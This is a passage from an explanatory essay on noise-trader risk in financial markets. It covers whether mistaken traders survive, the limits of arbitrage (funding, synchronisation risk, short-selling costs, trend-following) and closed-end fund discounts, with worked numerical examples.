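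The model doesn't show this loss, because its economy has no beginning and the original owners lived infinitely long ago. De Long and colleagues point out that in practice the loss falls on whoever first sells a security to the public, which for a company's shares is the entrepreneur. Conversely, if noise traders left for good, or the asset's owners found a way to turn it into the safe asset, its price would jump to 1 and whoever held it that day would collect the whole gain.

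De Long and colleagues argue that noise traders do nothing useful to earn their higher return, since the only risk they bear is one they create. Loewenstein and Willard disagree. As Arnold and Brunner (2012) summarize their view in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, noise trading makes people's consumption vary, so the risk is as real as any other, and a price that reflects it need not be a bubble.

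In the 1990 model, total consumption rises and falls with opinion even though dividends never change. When the young are bullish, they pay the old more for the unsafe asset. The old spend the money, and the young have less to put in the safe asset. Anyone who has to sell next period therefore faces a real risk, which is a good reason not to call the whole discount an error by investors. But the risk would disappear without noise traders, so it isn't a reason to think they benefit society.

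### How large the errors have to be

Noise traders need a large discount to earn more than rational investors, but too large a discount makes the average price negative. A calculation that is not taken from the paper uses the model's two formulas to find the range of discounts between these limits.

The gap favors noise traders when

2γV > μ(ρ* + s²/ρ*)

The average price is positive when

2γV < r + μρ*

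Both can be true only if μ(ρ* + s²/ρ*) is less than r + μρ*. The μρ* on each side cancels, which leaves

μs² < rρ*

The original example easily satisfies the inequality, with 0.0002 on the left and 0.002 on the right. But noise traders earn more than rational investors only if γ is at least 121. The example's γ of 150 meets this requirement, but values of 100, 50, 10 and 5 do not. At γ = 121 the average price is 0.90, and higher values of γ lower it further. With γ = 5 and an interest rate of 10 percent, no combination of μ, ρ* and s gives both an advantage to noise traders and a positive average price.

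The condition also limits how much noise can move the price. Suppose half of investors are noise traders and r is 0.10. If noise gives the price a standard deviation of 0.05, noise traders must overestimate next period's price by more than 0.06 on average. If the standard deviation is 0.15, which is closer to how much stock markets move in a year, the average overestimate must exceed 0.54. Both figures double if the average price must be at least 0.5 instead of just above zero.

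It is hard to believe that half of investors are that wrong year after year. The basic model can produce a lasting noise-trader advantage or realistic price swings, but it can't plausibly produce both. This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that each generation makes new errors, independent of the last generation's. Errors that last several periods would move prices further and change the calculation.

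In their 1987 appendix, De Long and colleagues showed that noise traders can at least match sophisticated investors' returns when prices cannot go negative. In their example with a small chance of confiscation, optimistic noise traders hold the whole supply of the risky asset, but at a price where it earns no more on average than the safe asset. When noise traders are pessimistic, both groups hold the same amount. The two groups therefore earn the same average return. Noise traders would earn more if they bought slightly less when optimistic, because sophisticated investors would then hold the rest and require a higher average return for bearing the risk.

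Uncertain dividends make a noise-trader advantage much easier to get. If the dividend has variance d, V + d replaces V in the return gap:

average gap = ρ* − μ(ρ*² + s²) / (2γ(V + d))

If γ is 5 and the dividend of 0.10 has a standard deviation of 0.05, with the other numbers unchanged from the original example, the average price is about 0.84 and noise traders earn about 0.0045 more per period than rational investors. This is almost the same lead as before, with a thirtieth of the risk aversion. Noise traders also no longer need to be numerous, since their lead approaches the full 0.02 as their share of investors approaches zero.

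But about 97 percent of the risk in this version comes from dividends. Adjusted for that risk, the asset's fundamental value is 0.75, so it is overpriced at 0.84. Noise traders earn more because they hold more of an asset that pays people to bear dividend risk, and they would even if their opinions never changed. De Long and colleagues considered this the less interesting result, though it is the more believable one at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

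## Whether noise traders disappear in the long run

Friedman expected people who misjudge prices to lose their money. Noise traders' higher average return doesn't prove him wrong, because a group can earn more on average while nearly all its members go broke. A group can also lose almost all its wealth and still move prices. So there are three separate questions: whether noise traders earn more on average, whether they keep a lasting share of the market's wealth, and whether they have a lasting effect on prices.

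In the 1990 model, moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more than rational investors. The model doesn't cover whether they accumulate more wealth over the long run, because nobody in it lives long enough to do so. De Long and colleagues asked instead whether noise traders would win converts.

### When newcomers copy success

They had in mind a pension fund that looks for a new money manager by checking who did well recently. In their extended model, most of each generation invests as the last one did, but a few people switch to whichever strategy earned more. If μₜ is the noise traders' share of generation t, then

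μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ζ(Rₙ − Rᵢ)

where Rₙ and Rᵢ are the returns that noise traders and sophisticated investors actually earned, and ζ measures how readily people switch. The share cannot go below 0 or above 1. De Long and colleagues solved the model only for ζ close to zero, so that investors can ignore the effect of switching on next period's price.

On average, noise traders gain converts when the return gap is positive and lose them when it is negative. If dividends are safe, the gap is zero at

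μ* = (1 + r)²(ρ*² + s²) / (2γρ*s²)

which is about 0.40 in the running example. The share doesn't stay there. Above it, noise traders win converts, and their growing numbers make them riskier to bet against, which increases their lead. Below it, they lose converts and fall further behind. In the long run they either take over or effectively vanish. If they take over, the average price of an asset worth 1 falls to about 0.21.

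Dividend risk changes this, because it lets even a tiny group of optimists earn more than sophisticated investors and so gain converts. In the running example, a standard deviation of 0.004 in the dividend of 0.10 is enough for noise traders to earn more whatever their share of investors, so they take over. With γ = 5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, their share rises when it is below about 66 percent and falls when it is above, so it settles near that level.

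De Long and colleagues concluded that noise traders never disappear under this imitation rule when dividends are risky, but that holds only for noise traders who are bullish on average. Pessimistic noise traders earn less than sophisticated investors whatever their share of the investor population, so they disappear as investors imitate the higher earners.

Bullish noise traders disappear too if newcomers copy the investors with the highest realised utility instead of the highest realised returns, because the noise traders' extra risk outweighs their higher return. A bad year also drives away more followers than a good year attracts, because a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it.

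De Long and colleagues thought the utility rule had "considerable appeal" but preferred the one based on returns. They argued that many investors credit a high return to skill and don't ask how much risk produced it. They also pointed out that Friedman had predicted lower returns for noise traders, and had not claimed that successful ones would fail to attract imitators. Their argument about skill seems right about how people choose funds. But it means noise traders persist in the model because newcomers make a second mistake, about risk, on top of the noise traders' own mistake about prices.

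### Average wealth and typical wealth

De Long and colleagues warned against making too much of noise traders' higher average return. If noise traders could save and reinvest over many periods, their riskier portfolios might give them a small chance of enormous wealth but leave them "poor virtually for certain". They wanted a test of survival that accounted for this, but could not find a tractable one for a model in which noise traders affect prices.

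A repeated bet shows how the average can mislead. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a bettor can stake any part of her wealth on heads at even odds. To make her wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run, she should stake 20 percent of it each time. A second bettor follows the same principle but believes the chance of heads is 80 percent, so he stakes 60 percent. Both start with $1,000 and bet 100 times.

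| | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes 20 percent | $50,500 | $7,490 |
| Stakes 60 percent | $83.5 million | $0.21 |

The overconfident bettor's average wealth grows by 12 percent a round, compared with 4 percent for his rival. But a win multiplies his wealth by 1.6 and a loss by 0.4, so one of each leaves him with 64 percent of what he had. With the usual 60 heads and 40 tails, he loses almost everything. He has about a 9 percent chance of finishing with more than he started with, and about a 1.5 percent chance of beating a rival who bets on the same tosses. Roughly half of his $83.5 million average comes from games with 86 or more heads, which happen about once in 77 million games.

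Long-run survival therefore depends on the average growth rate of wealth, meaning the average of its logarithm. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley credit this point to a 1961 paper by Leo Breiman and object that the 1990 paper's result about average returns implies nothing about survival.

### The 1991 paper

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, model the wealth of noise traders who misjudge how much returns vary and so take too much risk. The paper's main simplification is that these traders do not affect prices. Under this assumption, they can earn higher average returns than equally risk-averse rational investors, and the probability that they eventually hold a high share of total wealth can be close to one, even though they consume more.

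In the coin bet, a mistake can help someone's wealth grow. Most people are more cautious than the growth-maximising bettor, who stakes 20 percent and has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. Suppose two bettors each have a coefficient of 3. One knows the true odds and stakes 6.7 percent of her wealth, and her median wealth after 100 rounds is about $3,080. The other mistakenly believes the chance of heads is 80 percent and stakes 22.7 percent, and his median wealth is about $7,210. His overconfidence offsets his caution and brings him close to the growth-maximising stake. He typically ends up with most of their combined money, but she is still better off by her own standards because she doesn't think the faster growth is worth the risk.

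Blume and Easley made two objections to the 1990 and 1991 papers, which they call "surprisingly influential". The first concerns the assumption that prices are fixed. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders could profit from the noise traders' errors.

Their other objection is to the 1991 paper's argument that noise traders may fail individually but thrive as a group, because a lucky few grow rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley tested this with traders who each bet on a separate coin. With infinitely many overconfident traders, enough are always lucky to keep the group's total wealth growing at the average rate. With any fixed number, however large, the lucky streaks eventually end and the group's share of wealth goes to zero. Real markets have a finite number of traders, so Blume and Easley regard the second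 calculation as the relevant one. In the example above, even if a million bettors staked 60 percent, it is very unlikely that any of them would have one of the runs that account for half the average.

### Betting against each other

The bettors could also trade with each other instead of at fixed odds. One contract pays $1 if the coin lands heads and another pays $1 if it lands tails. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, traders have logarithmic utility, which is a relative risk aversion of 1, and are equally patient. Each spends the same fraction of his wealth every period and divides the rest between the contracts according to his beliefs. The price of the heads contract is the average probability that traders assign to heads, weighted by their wealth.

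If two traders start with equal wealth, and one correctly believes the probability of heads is 60 percent while the other believes it is 80 percent, the contract costs 70 cents. Each head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. After 12 heads and 8 tails, the accurate trader is about eight times as rich as the other, and the price is 62 cents. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the accurate trader is about 35,000 times as rich. Blume and Easley note that wealth shifts between traders exactly as a statistician using Bayes' rule would shift belief between competing theories.

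The result is much more general than the example. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000, for a standard model of an economy with productive assets, that among equally patient traders the survivors are those with correct expectations. Blume and Easley extended this to any economy with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome, as long as total income stays within fixed limits. For an accurate trader a and a mistaken trader b who are equally patient, their condition is

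u_b′(c_b) / u_a′(c_a) = k × Pₐ / P_b

Here u′(c) is the value a trader places on a little more consumption, k is a constant, and P is the probability that each trader gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. As evidence builds up, Pₐ/P_b grows without limit. The accurate trader can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so the value she places on a little more consumption never falls to zero. The value the mistaken trader places on it must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if his consumption approaches zero.

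This holds whatever the traders' attitudes to risk, so the cautious optimist who did so well at fixed odds would lose here, partly because he saves less. Suppose the two cautious bettors choose how much to spend each round, as well as how much to stake. The optimist expects his bets to do so well that he thinks he can afford to save less, and he carries forward about 4 percent less of his wealth each round than his rival does. His bolder bets gain him only about 0.9 percent a round, so he falls behind even though the odds are still fixed.

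Hanson's remark that survivors dominate markets is most clearly true in this setting. But selection can only favor beliefs that traders already hold. If nobody believes 60 percent, the price settles on the belief closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to what happens. If several traders tie for closest, they can all survive while the price keeps swinging between their beliefs.

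Selection is also slow when errors are small. The trader who believes the chance of heads is 80 percent typically falls to a tenth of his rival's wealth in about 22 rounds, while a trader who believes it is 62 percent takes about 2,700.

### When mistaken traders win

A trader with less accurate beliefs can survive if he is more patient. Suppose the accurate trader values consumption next period at 0.85 of consumption now. The trader who believes the chance of heads is 80 percent will overtake her if he values next period's consumption at more than about 0.94, because his extra saving outweighs his losses from bad bets. The price of the heads contract then goes to 80 cents and stays there.

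Accurate traders also need markets where they can bet on what they know. Blume and Easley built an example with one asset that always doubles the buyer's money. One trader knows this, and another expects his money to triple. Both have low enough risk aversion that expecting a higher return makes them save more, so the optimist saves more every period. The two start with equal wealth, and ten periods later the accurate trader has less than 2 percent of their combined total. She can't bet against his forecast because the only asset is one they both want to own. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived, but they use it to show that a missing market can be enough to protect a mistaken trader. The 1990 model is also missing a market. No contract in it pays out according to the next generation's mood, and people who haven't been born yet can't sell insurance against it.

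Growth further complicates the question. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, studied complete markets in an economy whose output has no upper limit. Two traders each start with half of a share that pays a single dividend on a distant final day, and they consume nothing until then. One of them misjudges how fast the dividend is growing. With logarithmic utility, he always loses in the long run. With higher risk aversion, he ends up with almost all the wealth if he is moderately optimistic. A draft of the paper (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) puts the upper limit on his error at 2(γ − 1)σ², where γ is now relative risk aversion and σ is the volatility of dividend growth. If γ is 2 and σ is 18 percent a year, he wins if he overestimates growth by up to about 6.5 percentage points a year, and loses if he overestimates it by more or underestimates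 it.

This result supports part of the 1991 paper's conclusion in a model where noise traders do affect prices. It also corrects the paper's method, which tested whether a very small trader's share of wealth would grow at prices set by everyone else. By that test, both traders survive at some levels of optimism. When Kogan and colleagues included the small trader's effect on prices, only one survived, except when optimism was exactly at the limit.

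The result depends heavily on nobody consuming before the final day. In the working-paper version of *Market selection* (2017), Kogan, Ross and colleagues reported that inaccurate forecasters do lose their influence if there is a limit on the economy's total income or on relative risk aversion, but that this finding doesn't extend much further. The traders in the 2006 model have constant relative risk aversion, so the moderate optimist would probably not win if he and his rival also consumed before the final day.

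### Moving prices with almost no money

Friedman assumed that traders who lose their money stop affecting prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in another draft, gave an example in which they don't. A share pays a single dividend between 0 and 1, with high dividends more likely than low ones. If everyone is rational and has logarithmic utility, the share costs half as much as a riskless bond that pays 1. Suppose a noise trader wants 99 percent of the first 0.01 that the share pays. By their formulas, the trader needs only about 3 percent of all wealth to buy this, yet the share's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's.

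He can do this because he is buying what other people would need most in a disaster. The dividend has a one in 10,000 chance of being below 0.01, and if it is, he takes nearly all of it. Everyone else would be left with almost nothing, so they will pay far more for a bond that is certain to pay 1, and the share loses half its value relative to the bond.

Ordinary pessimism can have a similar effect to that noise trader's very peculiar tastes. In the 2003 draft, Kogan and colleagues considered a trader who expects dividends to shrink by about 1 percent a year when they are growing by 12 percent, in a model whose final day is 400 years away. After 100 years, he typically has less than a hundred-billionth of all wealth, because he has spent so much on bets that pay only in terrible times. But those bets still affect the price of protection against terrible times, and the share's volatility is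 about 90 percent a year instead of 18 percent. His influence typically lasts about a third of the 400 years.

These numbers show that losing wealth is not the same as losing influence. But they are a poor guide to how long influence lasts in real markets, where shares pay dividends along the way and few people would stay so wrong for a century.

Nearly all the results about wealth also assume that the same traders stay in the market forever. De Long and colleagues suggested a "P.T. Barnum rule", under which a noise trader is born every minute, so noise traders matter even if each eventually goes broke. Friedman's changing body of amateurs would have the same effect. Blume and Easley left imitation out of their models, arguing that in well-developed financial markets wealth may change hands much faster than people learn from one another. But they thought people might copy each other's opinions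 faster than they trade in small, slow markets, such as the housing market in Ithaca, New York.

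## What stops informed traders from closing the gap

In the 1990 model, informed traders hold back because they dislike risk and must sell after one period. Real traders can often wait longer, and many dislike risk far less than the investors in the worked example. But they face other obstacles, some of which would stop even a trader who didn't mind risk.

### Having to sell too soon

In the 1990 model, an investor who lived forever could remove the discount because she would never have to sell. De Long and colleagues also considered investors with long but finite lives. These investors bet more than those who live for only two periods, because they collect more dividends before they have to sell at an uncertain price and can sell early if the price recovers.

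The dividends alone make a large difference. In the original example, with γ = 150 and an average price of 0.852, an investor who holds a unit for one period expects to gain 0.0148 after paying interest. If she holds it for ten periods, she expects to gain 0.236, and her sale price is no more uncertain than after one period. By the model's demand rule, she would buy about 9.5 units instead of 0.60, even if she ignored the chance to sell early. The discount shrinks as the number of investors like her grows.

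Short horizons matter in the 1990 model because each sale exposes the seller to the mood of a new generation. In the 1987 version, De Long and colleagues concluded that a market allocates capital worse the more short-term traders dominate it. Both results contradict economists' standard argument that horizons don't matter. According to that argument, someone who buys a share to sell it in an hour must estimate what the next buyer will pay, which depends on what the buyer after that will pay, and so on, so a chain of short-term traders should value the share just as one long-term investor would.

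Traders' short lives in the model represent arrangements such as pension funds reviewing their money managers every three years. Whether three years is a short horizon depends on how long noise traders stay wrong.

### Errors that last

The basic model gives each generation a fresh error. Suppose instead that each generation inherits a fraction φ of the last one's departure from average bullishness, and adds a new random part η:

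ρₜ₊₁ − ρ* = φ(ρₜ − ρ*) + ηₜ₊₁

Economists call this an AR(1) process. Today's mood now adds μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r − φ) to the price instead of μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r). If r is 0.10 and φ is 0.9, the denominator falls from 1.1 to 0.2, so the same change in mood moves the price 5.5 times as far. The reason is the same as for lasting average bullishness in the basic model.

If the new random part varies as much as the whole error did before, the risk of holding the asset for one period also rises by a factor of 5.5. The price's long-run standard deviation rises by a factor of about 12.6, because old shocks persist while new ones arrive. In the worked example, one-period risk rises from 0.009 to 0.05, and the long-run standard deviation from 0.009 to 0.115.

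Suppose the price is one long-run standard deviation above its average. Without persistence, a short seller expects the whole excess to disappear by next period. With φ = 0.9, she expects only a tenth of it to disappear. Counting the interest on her extra sale proceeds, and leaving aside the asset's average return, her expected gain is 1.1 times her one-period risk without persistence and 0.46 times with it. Persistence therefore makes the typical pricing error more than twelve times as large, while the expected gain from betting against it, relative to risk, falls by more than half.

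The complaint that the model needs absurdly cautious investors also loses much of its force when noise traders' errors persist. With φ = 0.9, a γ of 5 produces a discount of 0.25 and an average price of 0.85, almost the same as a γ of 150 did without persistence. At γ = 5, noise traders still earn about 0.030 less per period than sophisticated investors. They earn more once γ exceeds about 12.5, compared with 121 without persistence, but the average price is then below 0.48.

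Persistent errors also make it easier to reconcile a noise-trader advantage with realistic price swings. With fresh errors each period and a one-period standard deviation of 0.15, noise traders had to overestimate the next price by more than 0.54 on average to have an advantage. With φ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.095, which is still a large error to keep making but no longer an unbelievable one.

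The arbitrageurs in these calculations know exactly how quickly pricing errors fade, but real ones have to estimate it. Summers had shown that slowly fading errors are hard to detect even in long runs of data. De Long and colleagues pointed out that speculators face the same statistical problem as economists, so real arbitrage is probably weaker than in the model.

### Other people's money

Even a trade that is certain to pay off can require more money before it does. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical futures contracts on German bonds, one trading at DM240,000 in London and the other at DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits DM6,500 with the exchanges. The two prices must meet by the delivery date. But if the Frankfurt price rises to DM250,000 first, she immediately owes that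 exchange another DM5,000. If she can't find the money, she has to close her position at a loss.

Most professional arbitrageurs trade with clients' money, and the clients usually don't understand the trades. When a fund loses money, its clients can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so it is reasonable for them to withdraw some of what is left. Shleifer and Vishny modeled this with arbitrageurs who are indifferent to risk.

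An asset will be worth 1 at date 3, and arbitrageurs know it. Only one unit exists, so its price equals the total amount spent on it. At date 1, pessimistic noise traders spend 0.7, which is 0.3 less than the asset is worth. Arbitrageurs spend all of their 0.2 in funds, which makes the price 0.9. At date 2, noise traders either recognise the true value or, in the bad case, become more pessimistic and spend only 0.6. If the arbitrageurs' clients always restored the funds to 0.2, the price in the bad case would be 0.8.

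Clients respond to performance instead. If arbitrageurs invested everything at date 1, their funds at date 2 are

F₂ = F₁ × [1 − a(1 − p₂/p₁)]

where a measures clients' sensitivity to losses. If a is 1, funds shrink only by what the trade lost. If a is 2, clients withdraw as much again. Withdrawals lower the price, which increases the loss and causes more withdrawals. To find where this ends, combine the formula with p₂ = 0.6 + F₂. With a = 2, the price is 0.72 and the funds are 0.12.

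Arbitrageurs have lost 0.04 on the trade, and clients have withdrawn another 0.04. The arbitrageurs have sold a quarter of their holdings at a price that would earn a buyer 39 percent by date 3, whereas in the 1990 model arbitrageurs bet most heavily when the price is furthest from its average.

| Clients' sensitivity (a) | Funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Units held at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
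| 0 (funds restored) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.771 | 0.222 |
| 1.2 | 0.164 | 0.764 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.720 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 |

The size of the effect depends on *a*. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, *a* = 1.2, and withdrawals lower the price by less than 0.01 beyond what trading losses do. With *a* = 2, each extra 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by 0.018.

Arbitrageurs could protect themselves by keeping some cash at date 1. With a = 2, they invest everything if the chance of deeper pessimism is below about 29 percent. If the chance is higher, they hold some money back, and the price at date 1 falls below 0.90.

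Shleifer and Vishny claim that clients who are sensitive to performance make prices worse in extreme cases, when arbitrageurs are fully invested and the gap widens. If a price recovers partway, the arbitrageurs' gains attract new money, which can speed up the rest of the recovery.

Shleifer and Vishny's argument also applies to single companies, which the 1990 model had to leave out because its arbitrageurs can diversify. Their arbitrageurs specialise in a few trades because each trade takes expertise, so they can't diversify away the risk. An error about one firm can therefore deter them from trading against it.

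### Waiting for everyone else

An arbitrageur with secure funding might still wait to trade. If she is too small to correct the price alone, she has to pay the costs of holding her position until enough others join her. Abreu and Brunnermeier call her uncertainty about when they will join "synchronisation risk" in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002).

In their model, an asset's value changes at a random moment but its price doesn't. Arbitrageurs learn of the change one after another, and none of them knows how early she is. The price corrects only when a certain fraction of them have traded. Each wants to trade just before that happens, since trading earlier means paying more in costs and trading later means missing the profit. She therefore waits until

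(chance of a correction per month) × (size of the mispricing) = monthly cost of the position

Suppose a share is 3 percent too expensive, holding a short position costs 1 percent of the price a month, and arbitrageurs learn of the error at an even rate over a year. At first, half of them must sell to correct the price. This fraction shrinks steadily to zero over three years as other traders lose confidence in the price. If arbitrageurs have no prior idea when the error began, Abreu and Brunnermeier's formulas imply that each waits 15 months after learning of it before selling, and that the price stays wrong for 18 months, including six months after every arbitrageur knows it is wrong.

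This waiting can last, even though the price must correct within three years, because the arbitrageurs have no agreed date to count back from. If they had one, everyone would want to sell just before it, then just before everyone else did, and so on back to the start. After a year everyone knows about the error, but the last to hear thinks she may have been the first, so she can't assume that the others know. Later everyone knows that everyone knows, and later still everyone knows that too, but the arbitrageurs never reach the point where everyone can take the error for granted.

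A trader who has sold short would gain by announcing that the asset is overpriced, whether he has found a real error or only wants to move the price, so Abreu and Brunnermeier doubted that others would believe such announcements. They also thought arbitrageurs might ignore important information because they expected everyone else to ignore it.

Bigger errors don't last as long in this model. If the share is 5 percent too expensive, each arbitrageur waits only a month and the price corrects after six months. Shleifer and Vishny found arbitrage weakest in extreme cases, but their model makes different assumptions. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the arbitrageurs together have enough money to correct the price, that nobody forces them out, and that noise traders don't push the price further away. Even for the 3 percent error, arbitrageurs don't wait if a short position costs less than about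 0.6 percent a month.

*Out of Sync*, a study of how profits vary among a stock's short sellers, found that these sellers often start at quite different times. When their timing was more spread out, stocks were more overpriced and took longer to correct, even when short selling was cheap. The theory of synchronisation risk predicts this pattern, although short sellers might also start at different times because some pricing errors are harder to recognise.

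### The cost of selling short

In the 1990 model, selling short is free. In practice, the short seller usually has to leave the sale proceeds in an account that pays little or no interest. If the asset is hard to borrow, the interest rate can be negative, which amounts to a lending fee.

These costs can keep a security overpriced even when shorting it carries no risk. The security in the earlier example will certainly pay $110 in a year, is worth $100 today and sells for $120. With 10 percent interest on the proceeds, a short seller made $22. With no interest, she makes $10. If she instead has to pay 10 percent of the proceeds, she has $108 at the end of the year, owes $110 and loses $2. Nobody could then profit from shorting the security until its price rose above about $122.

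A buyer of an underpriced asset doesn't face these costs, unless she also shorts something similar to protect herself against a general fall in prices. Abreu and Brunnermeier therefore expect overpricing to last longer than underpricing.

Governments and many funds' charters restrict short selling. As Daniel and Hirshleifer (2015) note in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, Edward Miller argued in 1977 that prices will be too high if optimists don't allow for the pessimists these limits keep out of the market. In a later model by José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong, some investors buy shares they know to be overpriced because they hope to sell them to someone more optimistic.

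In the version of the 1990 example with γ = 5, the average price was 1.092 and the average sophisticated investor was short about 11 units, which a ban on short selling would prevent. With γ = 150, the average price was 0.852 and she owned about 0.60 units, so a ban would usually make no difference to her. Limits on short selling can explain why an asset stays too expensive, but not the discount for noise trader risk.

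### Joining the trend

In all these cases, informed traders do too little to correct an error, but they may also make it worse. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) studied noise traders who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The *Journal of Finance* published it in June 1990, two months before the noise-trader paper appeared.

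Traders can behave this way without having a theory about trends. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* gives the example of stop-loss orders, which automatically sell an asset once its price has fallen by a set amount and so push the price down further.

Arnold and Brunner restate the model in a form that is easy to work through. Suppose everyone expects an asset to pay $100 at date 3. Informed traders learn at date 1 that the expected payment is $110, and ordinary investors learn this at date 2. At date 2, trend-followers buy half a unit for every dollar the price rose between dates 0 and 1, and the other investors are willing to sell one unit short for every dollar by which the price exceeds the expected payment.

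Without informed traders, the price stays at $100 until date 2 and then rises to $110. Trend-followers do nothing, because the price didn't rise at date 1. With informed traders, the price rises to $120 at date 1, as they buy from ordinary investors who haven't heard the news. At date 2, trend-followers see the $20 rise and want 10 units. The other investors, now including the informed ones, will sell 10 units short only if the price is $10 above what they expect the asset to pay. Informed traders know this, so they are willing to pay $120 at date 1.

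The general formula for the price is

p = v + Φα/(α − β)

where v is the original expected payment, Φ is the news, α is how strongly the other investors respond to a gap between price and expected payment, and β is how strongly trend-followers respond to a price rise. As β approaches α, the overshoot grows without limit.

The result depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner added one more trading date before the payment and let trend-followers respond only to the most recent price change. With informed traders, the price then goes to $110 and stays there, because trend-followers are no longer buying by the last trading date. Without informed traders, ordinary investors push the price from $100 to $110 a period later, trend-followers respond to that rise, and the price reaches $115, so informed traders now make the price more accurate. More generally, the overshoot is small if the news comes long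 before the payment and trend-followers respond mainly to recent price changes.

In the noise-trader paper, by contrast, rational speculation always pushes the price toward value. But De Long and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper that traders with short horizons may do better by anticipating the crowd than by waiting for its opinion to return to normal.

### When patient money arrives

If the price in Shleifer and Vishny's example is 0.72 and the asset will soon be worth 1, an investor with her own money and no clients to answer to should buy it. She wouldn't have to replace all the missing funds. With a = 2, an extra 0.10 at date 2 raises the price from 0.72 to 0.90, because the existing arbitrageurs then have no loss and their clients leave them with the full 0.2. More generally, arbitrage should attract more money wherever mispricing is large and lasting.

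Investors generally have plenty of money to buy bargains. Lee and So (2014), in *Alphanomics*, estimated that professional active managers controlled at least $60 trillion at the end of 2012. But an outsider would have to know that 0.72 is a bargain, and she sees only a falling price and specialists selling. Shleifer and Vishny argued that the people who understand a market have usually committed their money by the time the gap becomes extreme, while specialists from other markets lack the experience and reputation to enter.

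Clients could agree in advance not to withdraw their money. Some hedge funds lock it up for one to three years, and closed-end funds never have to return it, because their investors can leave only by selling their shares to someone else. But this can leave clients stuck with a bad manager, which Shleifer and Vishny think is why such arrangements are uncommon. In the early 1990s, closed-end funds held about $20 billion of American shares, while ordinary mutual funds held $617 billion. Even when clients can't leave, lenders can demand repayment, and a manager who fears future withdrawals may sell before anyone asks for money.

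The argument that arbitrage corrects mispricing is strongest where outsiders can check an asset's value and the wait for the price to correct is short. Shleifer and Vishny observed that professional arbitrage was concentrated in bonds, whose payments are nearly certain, and in currencies, where a central bank defending an exchange rate can make a wrong price fairly obvious. Managers with long records also keep more of their clients after a loss. Once a strategy is well known, clients can compare a losing manager with others who use it, and are less likely to blame her for a loss that those managers share.

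Shares that are cheap relative to measures such as a company's book value are a harder case. Shleifer and Vishny reported that a diversified portfolio of them had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in only about 60 percent of one-year periods, but much more often over five years. A manager holding such a portfolio would therefore trail the index in about four of every ten annual reviews. Managers can probably raise long-term money most easily for trades that pay off quickly.

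Gromb and Vayanos, in a survey of this research, group the costs of arbitrage into risk, short-selling costs, limits on borrowing and shortages of equity capital. Adding the problems of horizon, timing and trend-following, mispricing is likely to last when several of these conditions hold:

- Noise traders share an error that fades slowly.
- Informed traders must sell, or face a review, before the price is likely to recover.
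- No payment or public event will soon settle what the asset is worth.
- Arbitrageurs depend on clients or lenders who take their money back after losses, and outsiders can't judge the trade for themselves.
- No single trader can correct the price, and none knows when the others will act.
- The asset is overpriced, and selling it short is expensive or illegal.
- Trend-followers will buy after a rise, so informed traders can profit by buying first.

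## Evidence that mispricing persists in real markets

To show that a price is wrong, an economist has to know what the asset is worth. For an ordinary share, this means forecasting its dividends and deciding what return investors require for waiting and bearing risk. If the share then does unusually well, investors may have priced it too low, or the economist may have underestimated its risk. Fama described this in 1991 as the joint-hypothesis problem, meaning that any test of whether prices are right also tests a theory of what the right price would be.

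Economists can largely avoid the problem by comparing two assets that entitle their owners to the same payments. If the two sell for different prices, at least one price is wrong, whatever the correct theory of risk. Such pairs are too rare for economists to estimate how common mispricing is, but economists can use them to see how long a gap can last when everyone can see it.

### Closed-end funds

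Closed-end funds, whose investors can leave only by selling their shares to someone else, provide one such comparison. The shares often sell for much less than the fund's net asset value, which is the value of its securities minus its debts.

De Long and colleagues applied their model to closed-end funds by treating a fund's underlying portfolio as the safe asset and the fund's shares as the unsafe one. An arbitrageur can buy the shares at a discount and sell the portfolio short. Her only remaining risk is noise trader risk, in this case the chance that the discount is wider when she has to sell. The shares therefore trade at a discount on average, even if noise traders are neither bullish nor bearish about them.

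This explanation has several testable implications. Entrepreneurs should start new funds when noise traders are unusually bullish, since they can then sell shares backed by $1 of assets for more than $1. Discounts on different funds should move together, because in the model arbitrageurs earn no reward for bearing a risk they can diversify away. And a discount should shrink when a fund announces that it will let investors redeem their shares, since arbitrageurs then know when they can cash out. De Long and colleagues cited earlier studies that had found the second and third patterns, but nobody had yet tested the first.

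The most obvious rival explanation for the discounts is fees. Suppose managers take 0.75 percent of a fund's portfolio each year and shareholders receive 10 percent. Managers will eventually get 0.75/10.75, or about 7 percent, of the fund's value, so a discount of that size would be reasonable unless the managers are good enough to earn their fees. De Long and colleagues objected that funds with higher costs didn't sell at bigger discounts, and that fees can't explain why anyone buys a new fund at a premium.

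Fees seem to explain most of the average discount. Flynn (2005), in *Noise-trader Risk*, studied 462 American and Canadian funds between 1985 and 2001. He measured the discount as a percentage of the fund's price, so at a discount of 25 percent, $100 buys $125 of assets. The typical discount was about 6 percent, close to the 7 percent he considered a fair allowance for future expenses. If he is right, noise trader risk isn't needed to explain why the average fund trades at a discount.

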